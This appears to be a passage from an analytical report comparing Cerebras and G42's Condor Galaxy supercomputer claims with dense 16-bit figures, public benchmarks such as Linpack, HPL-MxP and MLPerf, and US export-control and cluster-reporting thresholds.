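In July 2023, eight months after Andromeda, Cerebras announced a network of nine larger clusters called Condor Galaxy. Its partner was G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that runs a cloud-computing business and develops Arabic language models. The two companies promised 36 exaflops by the end of 2024. They built three clusters with a combined advertised 16 exaflops, and by May 2026 the network had reportedly reached 20. These figures all count multiplications by zero that the chips skip. In dense 16-bit operations, even the full nine-cluster plan would have matched only about 4,400 H100s.

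### The plan of July 2023

The roadmap in Cerebras' *Introducing Condor Galaxy 1* (2023) had four phases. The two right-hand columns below convert each phase to dense figures, at 7.5 petaFLOP/s per CS-2 and 0.989 petaFLOP/s per H100.

| Planned date | CS-2 systems | Sites | Announced exaflops | Dense 16-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (running) | 32 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 243 |
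| Late 2023 | 64 | 1 | 4 | 0.48 | 485 |
| First half of 2024 | 192 | 3 | 12 | 1.44 | 1,456 |
| Second half of 2024 | 576 | 9 | 36 | 4.32 | 4,368 |

The announced figures work out to 62.5 petaFLOP/s per system, the same as Andromeda's and 8.3 times the dense peak. Cerebras disclosed the reason in the blog post, which lists the first cluster, CG-1, at "4 exaFLOPS of AI compute at FP16 with sparsity". In the press release of the same day, Cerebras put 4 and 36 exaflops in the headlines without a number format. It added "16 bit" further down but did not mention sparsity, so a careful reader of the press release alone would have taken 4 exaflops for a dense 16-bit figure.

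The advertised 4 exaFLOP/s also included systems that were not yet running. Only 32 of CG-1's 64 systems were running in July 2023, giving a dense peak of 0.24 exaFLOP/s, about a seventeenth of the advertised figure.

Cerebras and G42 called CG-1 the world's largest supercomputer for AI training. According to the trade publication The Next Platform, Meta trained Llama 2, which came out that month, on a system with 16,000 A100s. Those chips have a combined dense peak of about 5 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, which is ten times the peak of the completed CG-1 and more than that of all nine planned clusters together.

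The 36 exaflops are also a total across nine sites. Cerebras planned to connect the sites and described the first three as a single "distributed AI supercomputer" of 192 systems. But the companies' announcements do not describe any training run that used more than one site, so the relevant unit for training a single model is the 64-system cluster.

The reported prices are hard to reconcile. CG-1 cost more than $100 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The Next Platform treats $100 million as the price of the first 32 systems, including the cost of running them for G42, or about $3.1 million each. The trade outlet Data Center Dynamics (DCD) put the whole deal with G42 at $900 million. Spread over 576 systems, that is under $1.6 million each, although DCD gives the usual estimate as $2–3 million. Either G42 got a large discount or the $900 million did not cover all nine clusters. Cerebras'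 *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft share prospectus, lists total 2023 revenue of $78.7 million, so the company cannot have recorded even CG-1's full price as revenue that year.

### What Cerebras and G42 built

The first two clusters were finished on time. On November 15, 2023, the companies announced that CG-1 was complete and that they had started on CG-2, another 64 CS-2s. In the announcement, published in Industry Today as *Cerebras and G42 Complete 4 exaFLOP AI Supercomputer* (2023), they said the network would reach 8 exaflops "upon completion". CG-2 was finished by mid-March 2024, according to DCD, ahead of the roadmap's mid-year deadline.

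Cerebras built CG-2 in California, although SiliconANGLE reported in July 2023 that the company planned its next two sites in Austin, Texas, and Asheville, North Carolina. The most likely location is a floating data center in Stockton. Its owner signed a 2.5-megawatt agreement with Cerebras in 2023, according to Nautilus Data Technologies' *Cerebras Deploys World’s Fastest AI Chip at Nautilus*. Sixty-four CS-2s draw at most about 1.5 megawatts, which would leave power for the servers that store the weights. However, Nautilus does not mention CG-2, and it advertises the site with Cerebras' next chip, the WSE-3.

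Cerebras announced that chip on March 13, 2024, together with CG-3, a cluster of 64 of the new CS-3 systems in Dallas. It rated CG-3 at 8 exaflops, twice the figure for each earlier cluster. That day's two press releases differ on whether this capacity existed yet. In the one about the cluster, Cerebras (2024) wrote that CG-3 "brings the current total of the Condor Galaxy network to 16 exaFLOPs", under a headline about the companies breaking ground. In the one about the chip, Cerebras (2024) wrote that CG-3, which made up half of that total, was under construction, and quoted a G42 executive who said it would "soon" bring the total to 16.

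CG-3 was due in the second quarter of 2024 and almost certainly came later. In May of that year, Niall Ó Broin of Core42, the G42 subsidiary responsible for the project, told a supercomputing conference that installation would begin in June and end by September or October. In March 2025 Cerebras listed its Dallas data center as online. CG-3 probably began operating between those dates, but neither company seems to have announced exactly when.

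Ó Broin also described CG-3 as three times the size Cerebras had announced, with 192 CS-3s and 24 exaflops, according to AIwire's *Core42 Is Building Its 172 Million-core AI Supercomputer in Texas* (2024). His 172 million cores and nine square meters of silicon also fit 192 wafers, so this was probably not a slip in one number, although his four terabytes of on-chip memory do not fit, since 192 wafers have more than eight. Because 192 systems make three clusters of the standard size, he may have been describing CG-3 and the two after it. In August 2026, Cerebras' sales page *AI Supercomputers* still listed CG-3 with 64 systems and 8 exaflops.

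The other six clusters did not arrive in 2024. In its March 2024 releases, Cerebras no longer mentioned nine clusters or 36 exaflops, and promised "tens of exaflops" instead. An early version of the network's web page, Cerebras' *Condor Galaxy*, lists CG-1, CG-2 and CG-3 with a total of more than 16 exaflops. By January 2026 the total on the page had risen to more than 20, without a breakdown.

In May 2026, Middle East AI News' *G42, India finalise commercial framework for Condor Galaxy* also gave a total of 20 exaflops, spread over four locations in the United States, with four more systems planned, one of them in France. The article is a weak source, because its publisher produced it with the help of AI and it describes the original plan as three systems with 36 exaflops, but its total agrees with Cerebras' own. The extra 4 exaflops correspond to 64 CS-2s or 32 CS-3s, so about one of the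 six missing clusters seems to have been running almost a year and a half after all six were due.

The same article reports that G42 and the Indian government had settled the terms for another cluster of 64 CS-3s, which G42 will install and run with an Indian state computing centre. The Abu Dhabi Media Office (2026) had announced this machine in February, also at 8 exaflops.

### From training to inference

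In March 2025, Cerebras listed Dallas as online and called it an inference data center, meaning one that runs trained models to answer users' requests. The list also included Santa Clara, where CG-1 stands, and Stockton. Cerebras said it operated all three sites with G42. If CG-2 is in Stockton, these are the Condor Galaxy sites, but the announcement does not use that name.

Cerebras may have switched the training clusters to inference, or it may have put new systems next to them. It wrote that the inference sites used CS-3s, but CG-1 and CG-2 consisted of CS-2s, so the California sites at least had presumably received new machines. On its sales page from August 2026, Cerebras still invites customers to train models on Condor Galaxy. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 192 original systems still train models, so a list of training clusters that includes all three Condor Galaxy clusters at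 full size may be out of date.

### The WSE-3 and its missing dense figure

Cerebras' description of the WSE-3 is much like its early descriptions of the WSE-2, with plenty of specifications but no dense peak.

| | WSE-2 | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 7 nanometers | 5 nanometers |
| Transistors | 2.6 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Cores | 850,000 | 900,000 |
| Memory on the wafer | 40 gigabytes | 44 gigabytes |
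| Memory bandwidth | 20 petabytes/s | 21 petabytes/s |
| Peak power of the system | about 23 kilowatts | about 23 kilowatts |
| Most systems in one cluster, by design | 192 | 2,048 |
| Sparse 16-bit peak, as used for Condor Galaxy | 62.5 petaFLOP/s | 125 petaFLOP/s |
| Dense 16-bit peak | 7.5 petaFLOP/s | about 15 petaFLOP/s (inferred) |

Cerebras says the WSE-3 has twice the performance of the WSE-2. The simplest way to infer the WSE-3's dense peak is therefore to double the WSE-2's 7.5 petaFLOP/s, which gives 15 petaFLOP/s.

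The Next Platform gets a lower value, 12.5 petaFLOP/s, by dividing the advertised 125 by ten to remove the credit for skipped zeros. XPU.pub's *Cerebras WSE-3 Targets the Biggest AI Models with Twice WSE-2’s FP16 Performance* (2024) likewise warns that Cerebras' "AI compute" includes a tenfold multiple for sparsity. Sean Lie used a factor of ten in his 2022 talk, where the WSE-2 had a sparse peak of 75 petaFLOP/s. But the WSE-3's 125 is twice 62.5, not twice 75, so the factor here should be the 8.3 that Cerebras used for Andromeda and CG-1. Cerebras' WSE-3 announcement says that sparsity speeds up training "by up to 8x", and dividing 125 by 8 gives 15.6 petaFLOP/s.

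The design of the cores also supports the higher value. According to The Next Platform, each core can now work on eight 16-bit numbers at once, up from four. If the clock stayed at the WSE-2's 1.1 gigahertz, the peak would be:

900,000 cores × 16 operations × (1.1 × 10^9) ticks per second ≈ 15.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

The Next Platform guesses that the clock speed rose by 5%, which would raise the figure to 16.6 petaFLOP/s. So 15 petaFLOP/s is a reasonable estimate, with an error of perhaps 10–15% either way. At that rate, one WSE-3 has about the same 16-bit throughput as 15 H100s.

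The doubling came almost entirely from arithmetic circuits. Memory bandwidth rose by only 5%, so the chip can fetch about half as much data per operation as the WSE-2. Gwennap had named that ratio as the WSE-2's main advantage over GPUs. Cerebras gave up part of that advantage for higher peak performance, which makes sense for training language models.

With this estimate, the Condor Galaxy clusters compare as follows.

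| | Systems | Announced exaflops | Dense 16-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-1 | 64 CS-2s | 4 | 0.48 | 485 |
| CG-2 | 64 CS-2s | 4 | 0.48 | 485 |
| CG-3 | 64 CS-3s | 8 | 0.96 | 971 |
| The three together | 192 | 16 | 1.92 | 1,941 |
| Whole network, May 2026 | not published | 20 | about 2.4 | about 2,430 |
| India (planned) | 64 CS-3s | 8 | 0.96 | 971 |

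The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 have more than eight times the dense peak of CG-1, CG-2 and CG-3 combined. The Next Platform's lower value for the WSE-3 would reduce CG-3's equivalent to about 810 H100s.

### Four comparisons with other machines

**Google's TPU v4 cluster.** Cerebras wrote in July 2023 that the finished Condor Galaxy would be four times as powerful as "Google's largest announced TPU v4 pod". A pod is Google's name for a group of 4,096 of its own TPU v4 chips. The comparison only works with a figure of 9 exaflops, which Google Cloud had given as the peak of a whole data center in Oklahoma. That site has eight pods, and AIwire (2022) gives the peak of each chip as 275 teraFLOP/s in a 16-bit format. So:

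8 pods × 4,096 chips × (2.75 × 10^14) FLOP/s ≈ 9.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The 275 teraFLOP/s is a dense figure, so the 9 exaflops are dense too. On the same basis, Condor Galaxy's total is 4.32 exaflops rather than 36, a little under half of Google's. A single Google pod, at 1.13 exaFLOP/s, has more than twice the dense peak of CG-1. Google had announced its cluster more than a year before Cerebras made its claim, and only 32 of Condor Galaxy's 576 systems were running when Cerebras made it.

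In the same sentence, Cerebras said the full network had nine times the power of Nvidia's Israel-1 supercomputer, which implies 4 exaflops for Israel-1. Cerebras did not state the format, but its own 36 exaflops are at 16 bits with sparsity, so it most likely used the same kind of figure from Nvidia. In that case, Israel-1 would have a dense peak of 2 exaFLOP/s, and Condor Galaxy would have 2.2 times as much, not nine. The ratio would be 4.3 if the 4 exaflops were a sparse 8-bit figure, and the two machines would be nearly equal if it were a dense 16-bit one.

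Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras launches 900,000-core 125 PetaFLOPS wafer-scale processor for AI* equates one WSE-3 with 62 H100s, a comparison it calls theoretical. The number follows from dividing 125 petaFLOP/s by the H100's sparse 16-bit peak of about 2. Both figures are sparse, but Nvidia's is for a model with half of its weights at zero, while Cerebras' is for one with about seven out of eight at zero. Dividing the dense figures gives 15. For training at 8 bits, only about eight H100s would match the wafer, unless the WSE-3 also speeds up at 8 bits. XPU.pub notes that Cerebras has not disclosed such a mode.

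Counting exaflops with or without sparsity changes the price comparison for a buyer. The Next Platform estimated in 2024 that a very large Cerebras cluster would cost $23 million per sparse exaflop and Meta's Nvidia H100 systems $25 million. Without sparsity, its estimates were $234 million for Cerebras and $50 million for Nvidia. Using the dense peak of 15 petaFLOP/s would lower the Cerebras figure to about $195 million, still almost four times Nvidia's. These are a journalist's guesses at unpublished prices, but the gap is too large for a moderate error to close. The Next Platform concluded that a customer needs at least a fivefold gain from sparsity before the Cerebras machine can compete on price.

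Cerebras said in its draft prospectus of June 2024 that the CS-3 delivers three times more compute per unit of power than the leading server with eight GPUs. Nvidia's standard H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, which gives it 0.78 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt on dense figures, compared with 0.65 for the CS-3. On sparse figures, the CS-3 leads by a factor of 3.5. If Cerebras used peak figures, its claim about power therefore depends on sparsity as much as its exaflop claims do.

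### The 256-exaflop machine

The largest figure Cerebras gave in March 2024 was 256 exaflops, which is 2,048 CS-3s at 125 petaFLOP/s each. DCD called it "purported". The figure is a design limit, based on the network, weight store and software being able to handle up to 2,048 systems as one cluster. According to the prospectus, users can "scale workload compute up to 256 exaFLOPS". Cerebras did not announce a customer for a cluster of this size, and CG-3, the largest CS-3 cluster it announced at the same time, has 64 systems. The CS-2's design limit was 192 systems, and the Condor Galaxy clusters built from it had at most 64 systems each.

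The Next Platform estimated that a full-size cluster would cost $5–6 billion. Its processors would draw about 47 megawatts, and its dense peak would be about 31 exaFLOP/s, the same as about 31,000 H100s. That would have been a very large training cluster in 2024, about twice the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3.

Cerebras also said that 2,048 systems could train "Llama 70B" from scratch in one day, a claim that is easier to test than the exaflop figure for this hypothetical machine. The current model of that size was Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, that takes 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^23 operations. At full dense peak the cluster could perform 2.7 × 10^24 operations in a day, so it would need a utilisation of 32%. GPU clusters regularly exceed that, so the claim does not depend on skipping zeros.

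The difficulty is moving the weights, which every system must receive twice per batch. Seventy billion weights at 16 bits each come to 1.12 terabits. If a CS-3 takes in data no faster than a CS-2, at 1.2 terabits a second, the two transfers take about 1.9 seconds, which leaves time for at most 46,000 batches a day. Processing 2 trillion tokens in a day would therefore require batches of at least 43 million tokens, more than 13 times the 3.2 million used above for GPT-3. Such large batches are possible, but beyond a certain size each additional token in a batch improves the model less, so the developer might need more than 2 trillion tokens to reach the same quality.

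External memory capacity sets the maximum model size that Cerebras advertises. For the CS-3 this is 24 trillion parameters, which Cerebras says is ten times the size of GPT-4 and Gemini. Training such a model with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, would take about 6.9 × 10^28 operations, or almost 180 years on the 2,048-system cluster at 40% utilisation. A design that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need fewer operations. On the same assumptions, CG-1 would have needed about seven years to train a model with 600 billion parameters, the number its standard configuration supported.

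### The models trained on Condor Galaxy

The models that Cerebras and G42 actually trained on the clusters are much smaller. By March 2024 Cerebras had named five:

- **BTLM-3B-8K**, a compact model with about 3 billion parameters. Cerebras said it performed as well as models with 7 billion.
- **Crystal-Coder-7B**, with 7 billion parameters.
- **Jais-13B** and **Jais-30B**, bilingual models for Arabic and English with 13 and 30 billion parameters. Cerebras called them the best of their kind in the world.
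- **Med42**, a clinical model that G42's health company M42 developed with Core42.

Core42 used CS-2s to develop Jais and, according to AIwire, had acquired 64 of them, the same number as in the completed CG-1. When the partners announced that CG-1 was complete, they described both Jais models as already launched, so much of the training probably took place on some or all of the first 32 systems.

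Cerebras gave the models' sizes in these announcements but not the number of training tokens, which the parameter-based method also needs. The table therefore gives the compute required per 100 billion tokens and how long 32 CS-2s would take to supply it. The last column assumes 40% utilisation, a value taken from GPU clusters because Cerebras did not publish one for these runs.

| Model | FLOP per 100 billion tokens | Time on 32 CS-2s |
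|---|---|---|
| BTLM-3B-8K | 1.8 × 10^21 | 5 hours |
| Crystal-Coder-7B | 4.2 × 10^21 | 12 hours |
| Jais-13B | 7.8 × 10^21 | 23 hours |
| Jais-30B | 1.8 × 10^22 | 52 hours |

Training Jais-30B on a trillion tokens, for example, would have taken 1.8 × 10^23 operations, or about three weeks on 32 systems. That is less than a third of the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022.

Cerebras said Med42 was trained on CG-1 "in a weekend", which allows a different estimate. Two days on all 64 systems at 40% utilisation would yield at most 3.3 × 10^22 operations. That is ample for adapting an existing model to medicine, but a model trained from scratch with the same compute could have only about 17 billion parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter.

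By March 2024, a single training run on CG-1 could have used at most about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, again assuming 40% utilization. That run would have occupied the whole cluster from its launch, with 32 systems for the first 118 days and 64 for the next 119. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can do ten times as much computation in 90 days.

Cerebras writes on the Condor Galaxy web page that the network "trains the most demanding models in hours rather than days". The advertised 20 exaflops correspond to a dense peak of about 2.4 exaFLOP/s. At 40% utilisation of that peak, the network could perform about 8 × 10^22 operations a day, enough to train a model like BTLM in hours. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the 90-day job for 10,000 H100s, would take the network about a year, even if all its sites could work on it together.

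## Speed tests and legal thresholds that define size

Cerebras and G42 gave only peak speeds in their announcements about Condor Galaxy. Three public tests measure the speed a machine reaches in practice: the Linpack test behind the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, a lower-precision variant called HPL-MxP, and MLPerf Training, which times the training of a specified model. Most AI companies do not enter their largest clusters in any of these tests, and Cerebras seems never to have entered one. Lawmakers have written their own definitions of size, which, like the advertisements, differ in how they treat numerical precision and operations skipped because they involve zeros.

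### Linpack and the Top500

The Top500 has appeared every June and November since 1993. Owners of supercomputers volunteer a result from a program called High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a system of n equations with n unknowns. All the arithmetic must use 64-bit numbers, the precision that most simulations in physics and engineering need. The standard method takes about ⅔n³ operations, so the score is:

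**Linpack score = ⅔n³ ÷ time in seconds**

This formula sets the operation count regardless of what the chips did, so skipping zeros does not raise it. Entrants choose n and usually pick the largest problem that fits in memory, because the amount of arithmetic grows with the cube of n and the data only with its square.

John D. Cook's *Colossus versus El Capitan* argues that Linpack tests more than arithmetic, despite its reputation. The matrices shrink as the run goes on, and each multiplication has to wait for the one before, so network delays limit the speed near the end. The machine also has to run for hours without crashing and finish with the right answer, which is hard for a new system that still has some bad parts.

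The table gives the first five machines, and the seventh, from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026).

| Machine | Linpack result (exaFLOP/s) | Listed peak (exaFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% |
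| Eagle (Microsoft, US) | 0.561 | 0.847 | 66% |

El Capitan would rank ahead of LineShine by peak performance. None of the top ten changed places in November 2026 (TOP500, 2026).

Even a measured result is a best case. Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, points out that JUPITER passed one exaflop only by using all 5,884 of its nodes for two hours and seven minutes. A machine that size rarely has every node working in normal use. On HPCG, a second test that depends mainly on memory speed, LineShine ranks first in the world, but its 22 petaFLOP/s is 0.8% of its peak.

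### One machine, five sizes

Microsoft's Eagle is the best machine for comparing the ways of counting because it consists of H100s. According to Lockwood, 14,400 GPUs sustained 561.2 petaFLOP/s for 1,950 seconds in the run that took Eagle to third place in November 2023.

An outsider can check that these numbers are consistent. Speed times duration gives 1.09 × 10^21 operations, which the Linpack formula converts to a problem with about 11.8 million unknowns. At eight bytes per number, the matrix takes up 1.11 petabytes. The GPUs have 14,400 × 80 gigabytes of memory, or 1.15 petabytes, so Microsoft filled almost all of it, as expected of an entrant seeking a good score.

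Eagle's result comes to 39 teraFLOP/s per GPU. At 64 bits, Nvidia lists 67 for the H100's Tensor Cores and 34 for its ordinary circuits, which is how the result can exceed 34. The Top500's peak for Eagle works out to 59 per GPU, lower than Nvidia's 67, probably because the organisers use the advertised clock rate rather than the higher rate a chip can reach for short periods. Eagle therefore reached 66% of the Top500's peak and 58% of Nvidia's.

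| How to count Eagle's 14,400 H100s | exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Linpack result (64-bit, measured) | 0.56 |
| Peak in the Top500 (64-bit) | 0.85 |
| Dense 16-bit peak | 14.2 |
| Dense 8-bit peak | 28.5 |
| Sparse 8-bit peak | 57.0 |

The last figure is about a hundred times the first, mostly because of differences in precision and sparsity. Only a small part of the gap comes from Eagle running below its peak speed.

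Measured in dense 16-bit operations, Eagle is about 15 times as large as the Cerebras cluster CG-3, even though CG-3's advertised 8 exaflops is 14 times Eagle's figure of 0.56.

### HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision version

AI training doesn't need 64-bit numbers, so the people behind Linpack designed a variant that allows shorter ones. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, describe how it works. (Jack Dongarra is also one of the three people who have run the Top500.)

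1. The machine factorises the matrix, which is nearly all of the work, in low precision. It gets an approximate solution.
2. It then improves this solution step by step in 64-bit arithmetic, using the low-precision factors as a guide.
3. The answer must meet the same accuracy standard as in Linpack. A run that needs more than 50 rounds of improvement is invalid.
4. The score is the number of operations that the ordinary method would take, divided by the total time, including the improvement.

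A machine with fast low-precision circuits scores much higher on a mixed-precision test. El Capitan scored 1.742 exaflops on Linpack and 16.7 on HPL-MxP, according to HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*. LineShine, the world's fastest machine at 64 bits, has no accelerators. Its score rose only 3.6-fold, to 7.92 exaflops, which placed it fourth on the mixed-precision list.

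HPL-MxP measures performance, and its results are closer than Linpack's to what AI companies mean by an exaflop. Lockwood still considers it a poor test. He explains in *HPL-MxP* that the low-precision step takes almost all the time on a large problem, so halving the precision nearly doubles the score even though the problem is no harder. The matrices are also easier than Linpack's and demand less of the network. The Japanese research institute AIST demonstrated the weakness in 2025 by running the test on its ABCI 3.0 machine at both 16 and 8 bits, which earned the same machine both sixth and tenth place. The rules now require at least 16 bits.

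### MLPerf Training

The third test, MLPerf Training, measures "how fast systems can train models to a target quality metric", according to *Benchmark Suite Results* from MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the test. The result is a time in minutes, so nobody has to agree on how to count operations.

Measuring the time to reach a target also accounts for the effects of precision. Entrants may train with 4-bit numbers, and in June 2026 several did, each with a different recipe. If the lower precision makes the model learn badly, it needs more steps to reach the target, which add to its time. A company that believes in training with most weights at zero could use MLPerf's open division, where entrants may change the model, and its result would show whether skipping the multiplications by zero had shortened training.

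MLPerf entrants train for only a small part of a full training run. NVIDIA reports 7.07 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 of its GB200 chips. Even at their full dense 4-bit peak of about 10 petaFLOP/s each, those chips could perform only 3.5 × 10^22 operations in that time, less than a thousandth of the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP Meta used to train the model originally. A test this short can compare systems, but it can't show whether a cluster can run for three months.

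MLPerf doesn't measure how much a company owns either, because an entrant chooses how many chips to use. In June 2026, 24 organisations submitted results from 95 systems, according to MLCommons' press release *CORRECTION* (2026). They included Google, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and many server makers, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The Next Platform complained in 2022 that MLPerf had never become the universal benchmark its founders had hoped for.

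### Why most company clusters stay out

The November 2026 Top500 had 27 new systems, 5.4% of the list and the fewest ever, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Companies were nonetheless buying more computing hardware than ever. The list's organisers said that growth had moved to "AI factories", according to the trade outlet Network World, cited by 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. Lockwood says that AI companies and the big cloud providers "never really started submitting".

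The Next Platform has argued for years that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook, Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent could divide its data centers into enough machines to push everyone else off the list. Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, started with 100,000 H100s. At Eagle's 39 teraFLOP/s per GPU, it would have scored 3.9 exaflops, well above LineShine's result two years later.

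Companies rarely explain why they leave a machine off the Top500 list. Cook guesses in a blog that the owner may not care about a place on it, or that the machine may lack the network or the stability for a good score. Another likely reason is that a Linpack run occupies chips that could be training a model or serving customers. Linpack also measures 64-bit arithmetic, which AI companies hardly use. Dongarra and Luszczek note that 64-bit performance fell between Nvidia's H100 generation of chips and the next, Blackwell. A company that replaced its H100s with the same number of Blackwell chips could therefore train models much faster but get a worse Linpack score.

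Some companies do submit results. Microsoft entered Eagle, though its Azure chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, called it a "tiny fraction" of a larger machine. The Japanese telecoms company SoftBank came fifth on the HPL-MxP list of November 2025 with 3.3 exaflops, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025). Some public laboratories also stay away, including China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, according to The Next Platform. A machine's absence from the list is therefore no evidence that it is small or doesn't exist.

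### Cerebras and the public tests

Cerebras' cores have circuits for 16- and 32-bit numbers but not for 64-bit ones, so running Linpack, which requires 64-bit arithmetic, was never realistic. HPL-MxP would be possible in principle, but the wafer's memory is small for its speed. The largest 16-bit matrix that fits into a WSE-2's 40 gigabytes has about 141,000 rows. At its peak dense speed, the chip would factorise it in a quarter of a second, so any delay in moving data would sharply lower the score.

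Cerebras's absence from MLPerf is harder to explain, because the company sold its systems for training AI models, a task MLPerf measures. As of November 2022 it had never taken part, according to an article republished by StatNano (2022). It is not among the 24 entrants of June 2026, and there is no sign of an entry in between. The only reason it seems to have given is from 2019, when it said it put customers' problems before benchmarks, according to the newsletter 10 Years From Now. The newsletter calls it "baffling" that a company valued at $4 billion would not submit scores, because buyers then cannot compare its systems directly with other hardware.

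The complaint is fair. Working for customers is a good reason for a start-up to skip one round, but Cerebras has since found the staff to publish dozens of research papers. Benchmark entries take months of engineering, and Nvidia has far more people to tune its software. Cerebras may also have expected to lose on a dense model. The numbers above make that plausible, since a CS-2 has the dense peak of about eight H100s and costs several million dollars. A comparison of AI chips on the blog of SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, found that an A100 can reach 93% of its peak on a well-fitting matrix multiplication, but found too little public information to give a figure for Cerebras.

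Outside researchers have measured Cerebras hardware, mostly on physics. The US energy laboratory's experiment with a WSE-1, described earlier, reached 0.86 petaFLOP/s, a third of peak, mainly at 16 bits. Four later studies used the WSE-2:

- **Seismic waves, TotalEnergies (2022).** In *Massively Scalable Stencil Algorithm*, researchers from the French oil company and Cerebras simulated waves travelling through rock. They reached 0.503 petaFLOP/s at 32 bits, which is 7% of the chip's dense 16-bit peak. Half-length numbers would have been faster but too coarse.
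- **Seismic data, KAUST (2023).** A group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, again with Cerebras staff, compressed a set of seismic measurements until it fitted on 48 CS-2s. Its main result is a memory speed, 92.58 petabytes per second, so it gives no share of peak FLOP/s.
- **Nuclear reactors, Argonne (2023).** Researchers moved one step of a program that tracks particles in a reactor onto a WSE-2, where it ran 130 times as fast as on one A100.
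- **Atoms in metals, three US weapons laboratories (2024).** Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos worked with Cerebras on a simulation of up to 800,000 atoms, with one core for each atom. One wafer computed 179 times as many time steps per second as Frontier.

The last two results are impressive, but they are poor measures of size. A WSE-2 has the same peak dense 16-bit speed as 24 A100s, so a 130-fold gain must come from its fast local memory. In the simulation of metals, 800,000 atoms are far too few to keep Frontier's 37,632 chips busy, and adding chips stops helping long before all of them are in use. The wafer is faster because its cores can exchange results quickly.

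The KAUST paper reports a run on 35,784,000 cores, or 745,500 per system, which is 12% fewer than the 850,000 that Cerebras advertises. With that many cores, each system's dense peak would be 6.6 petaFLOP/s instead of 7.5.

None of these projects trained a language model. Argonne's 2022 work on virus genomes came closest, but the laboratory did not report what share of peak performance the work reached.

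### Export controls: speed times bits

Governments need a definition of size that holds up when a seller has an interest in the answer. The most careful one is in the US export rules, which require a licence to ship advanced chips to China and a number of other countries. The Commerce Department calls its measure total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = dense peak in teraFLOP/s × number of bits**

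The regulation (item 3A090 of the control list) bases a chip's total processing performance (TPP) on the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second. It counts each step as two operations, as datasheets do, and multiplies the total by the bit length of the input numbers. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest TPP applies. If it can process both sparse and dense matrices, the exporter must use the dense value.

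Multiplying speed by the number of bits removes the advantage of short formats. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits, a difference due to rounding.

A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The Commerce Department added it in October 2023 to keep buyers from getting around the limit by combining many small, advanced chips. A chip falls into the strictest class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92.

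| | H100 | WSE-2 | WSE-3 (inferred peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit peak (teraFLOP/s) | 989 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 120,000 | 240,000 |
| Area (mm²) | 814 | 46,225 | 46,225 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Density if sparse figures counted | 38.9 | 21.6 | 43 |

The WSE-2's TPP is 25 times the limit, and the H100's is about three times the limit. But the H100 has a higher performance density than the WSE-2, and both wafers, the WSE-2 and WSE-3, are below the 5.92 density threshold. If exporters had to use sparse figures, both wafers would be far above that threshold, and the WSE-3 would be denser than the H100.

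The wafer is in the strictest class only because its parts are connected. If TSMC cut a WSE-2 into its 84 dies, each would have a TPP of about 1,430 and a density of 2.6, too low for any of the limits. This makes some sense because the rule applies to what a buyer can get in one piece, and 84 loose dies without a fast network are worth much less than a wafer.

The TPP definition has remained in use through several policy changes. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped many countries' imports by their total TPP, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began case-by-case reviews of sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H100 meets both conditions, while a WSE-2 has nearly six times that TPP limit.

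### The American threshold for clusters

TPP applies to a chip. For whole clusters, the United States had a definition for about 15 months. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which obliged anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the government that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Until the Commerce Department worked out something better, a cluster counted as large if:

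- its machines stood in a single data center,
- a network of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them, and
- it had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The order's threshold applied to the peak speed of a single site, which settled two of the questions that a bare exaflop figure leaves open. The order also covered planned machines, since it included clusters that a company was still acquiring or developing. But it did not specify a number format or mention sparsity.

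| Reading of 10^20 operations per second | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 101,000 |
| Dense, 8-bit | 50,500 |
| Sparse, 8-bit | 25,300 |

With 100,000 H100s, Colossus had a dense 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second, just under the reporting threshold, but its 8-bit peak was almost twice the threshold. A company that wanted to avoid reporting such a machine could plausibly have argued that the 16-bit figure was the one that counted.

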